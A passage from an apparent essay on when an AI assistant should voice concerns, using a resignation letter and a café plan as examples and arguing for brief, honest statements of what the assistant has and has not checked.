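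Those replies are probably very common, because most requests don't call for a verdict. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formatted doesn't need the assistant's opinion of their business. OpenAI warns against excessive disclaimers, and it rejects a reply that begins by raising ethical questions when a user asks for a tobacco company's business plan. It illustrates when to speak up with a user who wants a resignation letter so they can quit the next day, but who has said before that they are saving for a home. The assistant points out the conflict before it drafts the letter, and the user decides once they understand the concern.

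OpenAI also tells its models to give people information about financial matters without giving definitive advice, so an assistant that follows this strictly might be reluctant to call the café too risky. It could still write "If the café closed within a year, you'd have nothing to fall back on", which is information that few people would mistake for support.

Sometimes the assistant has no view because it hasn't examined the question. It may have added up the café's costs without considering whether anyone in the neighbourhood wants another one. Not saying so is risky, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' research often took a neutral reply as approval. One sentence is enough to tell the user: "I've checked the sums, but not whether the café would attract enough customers."
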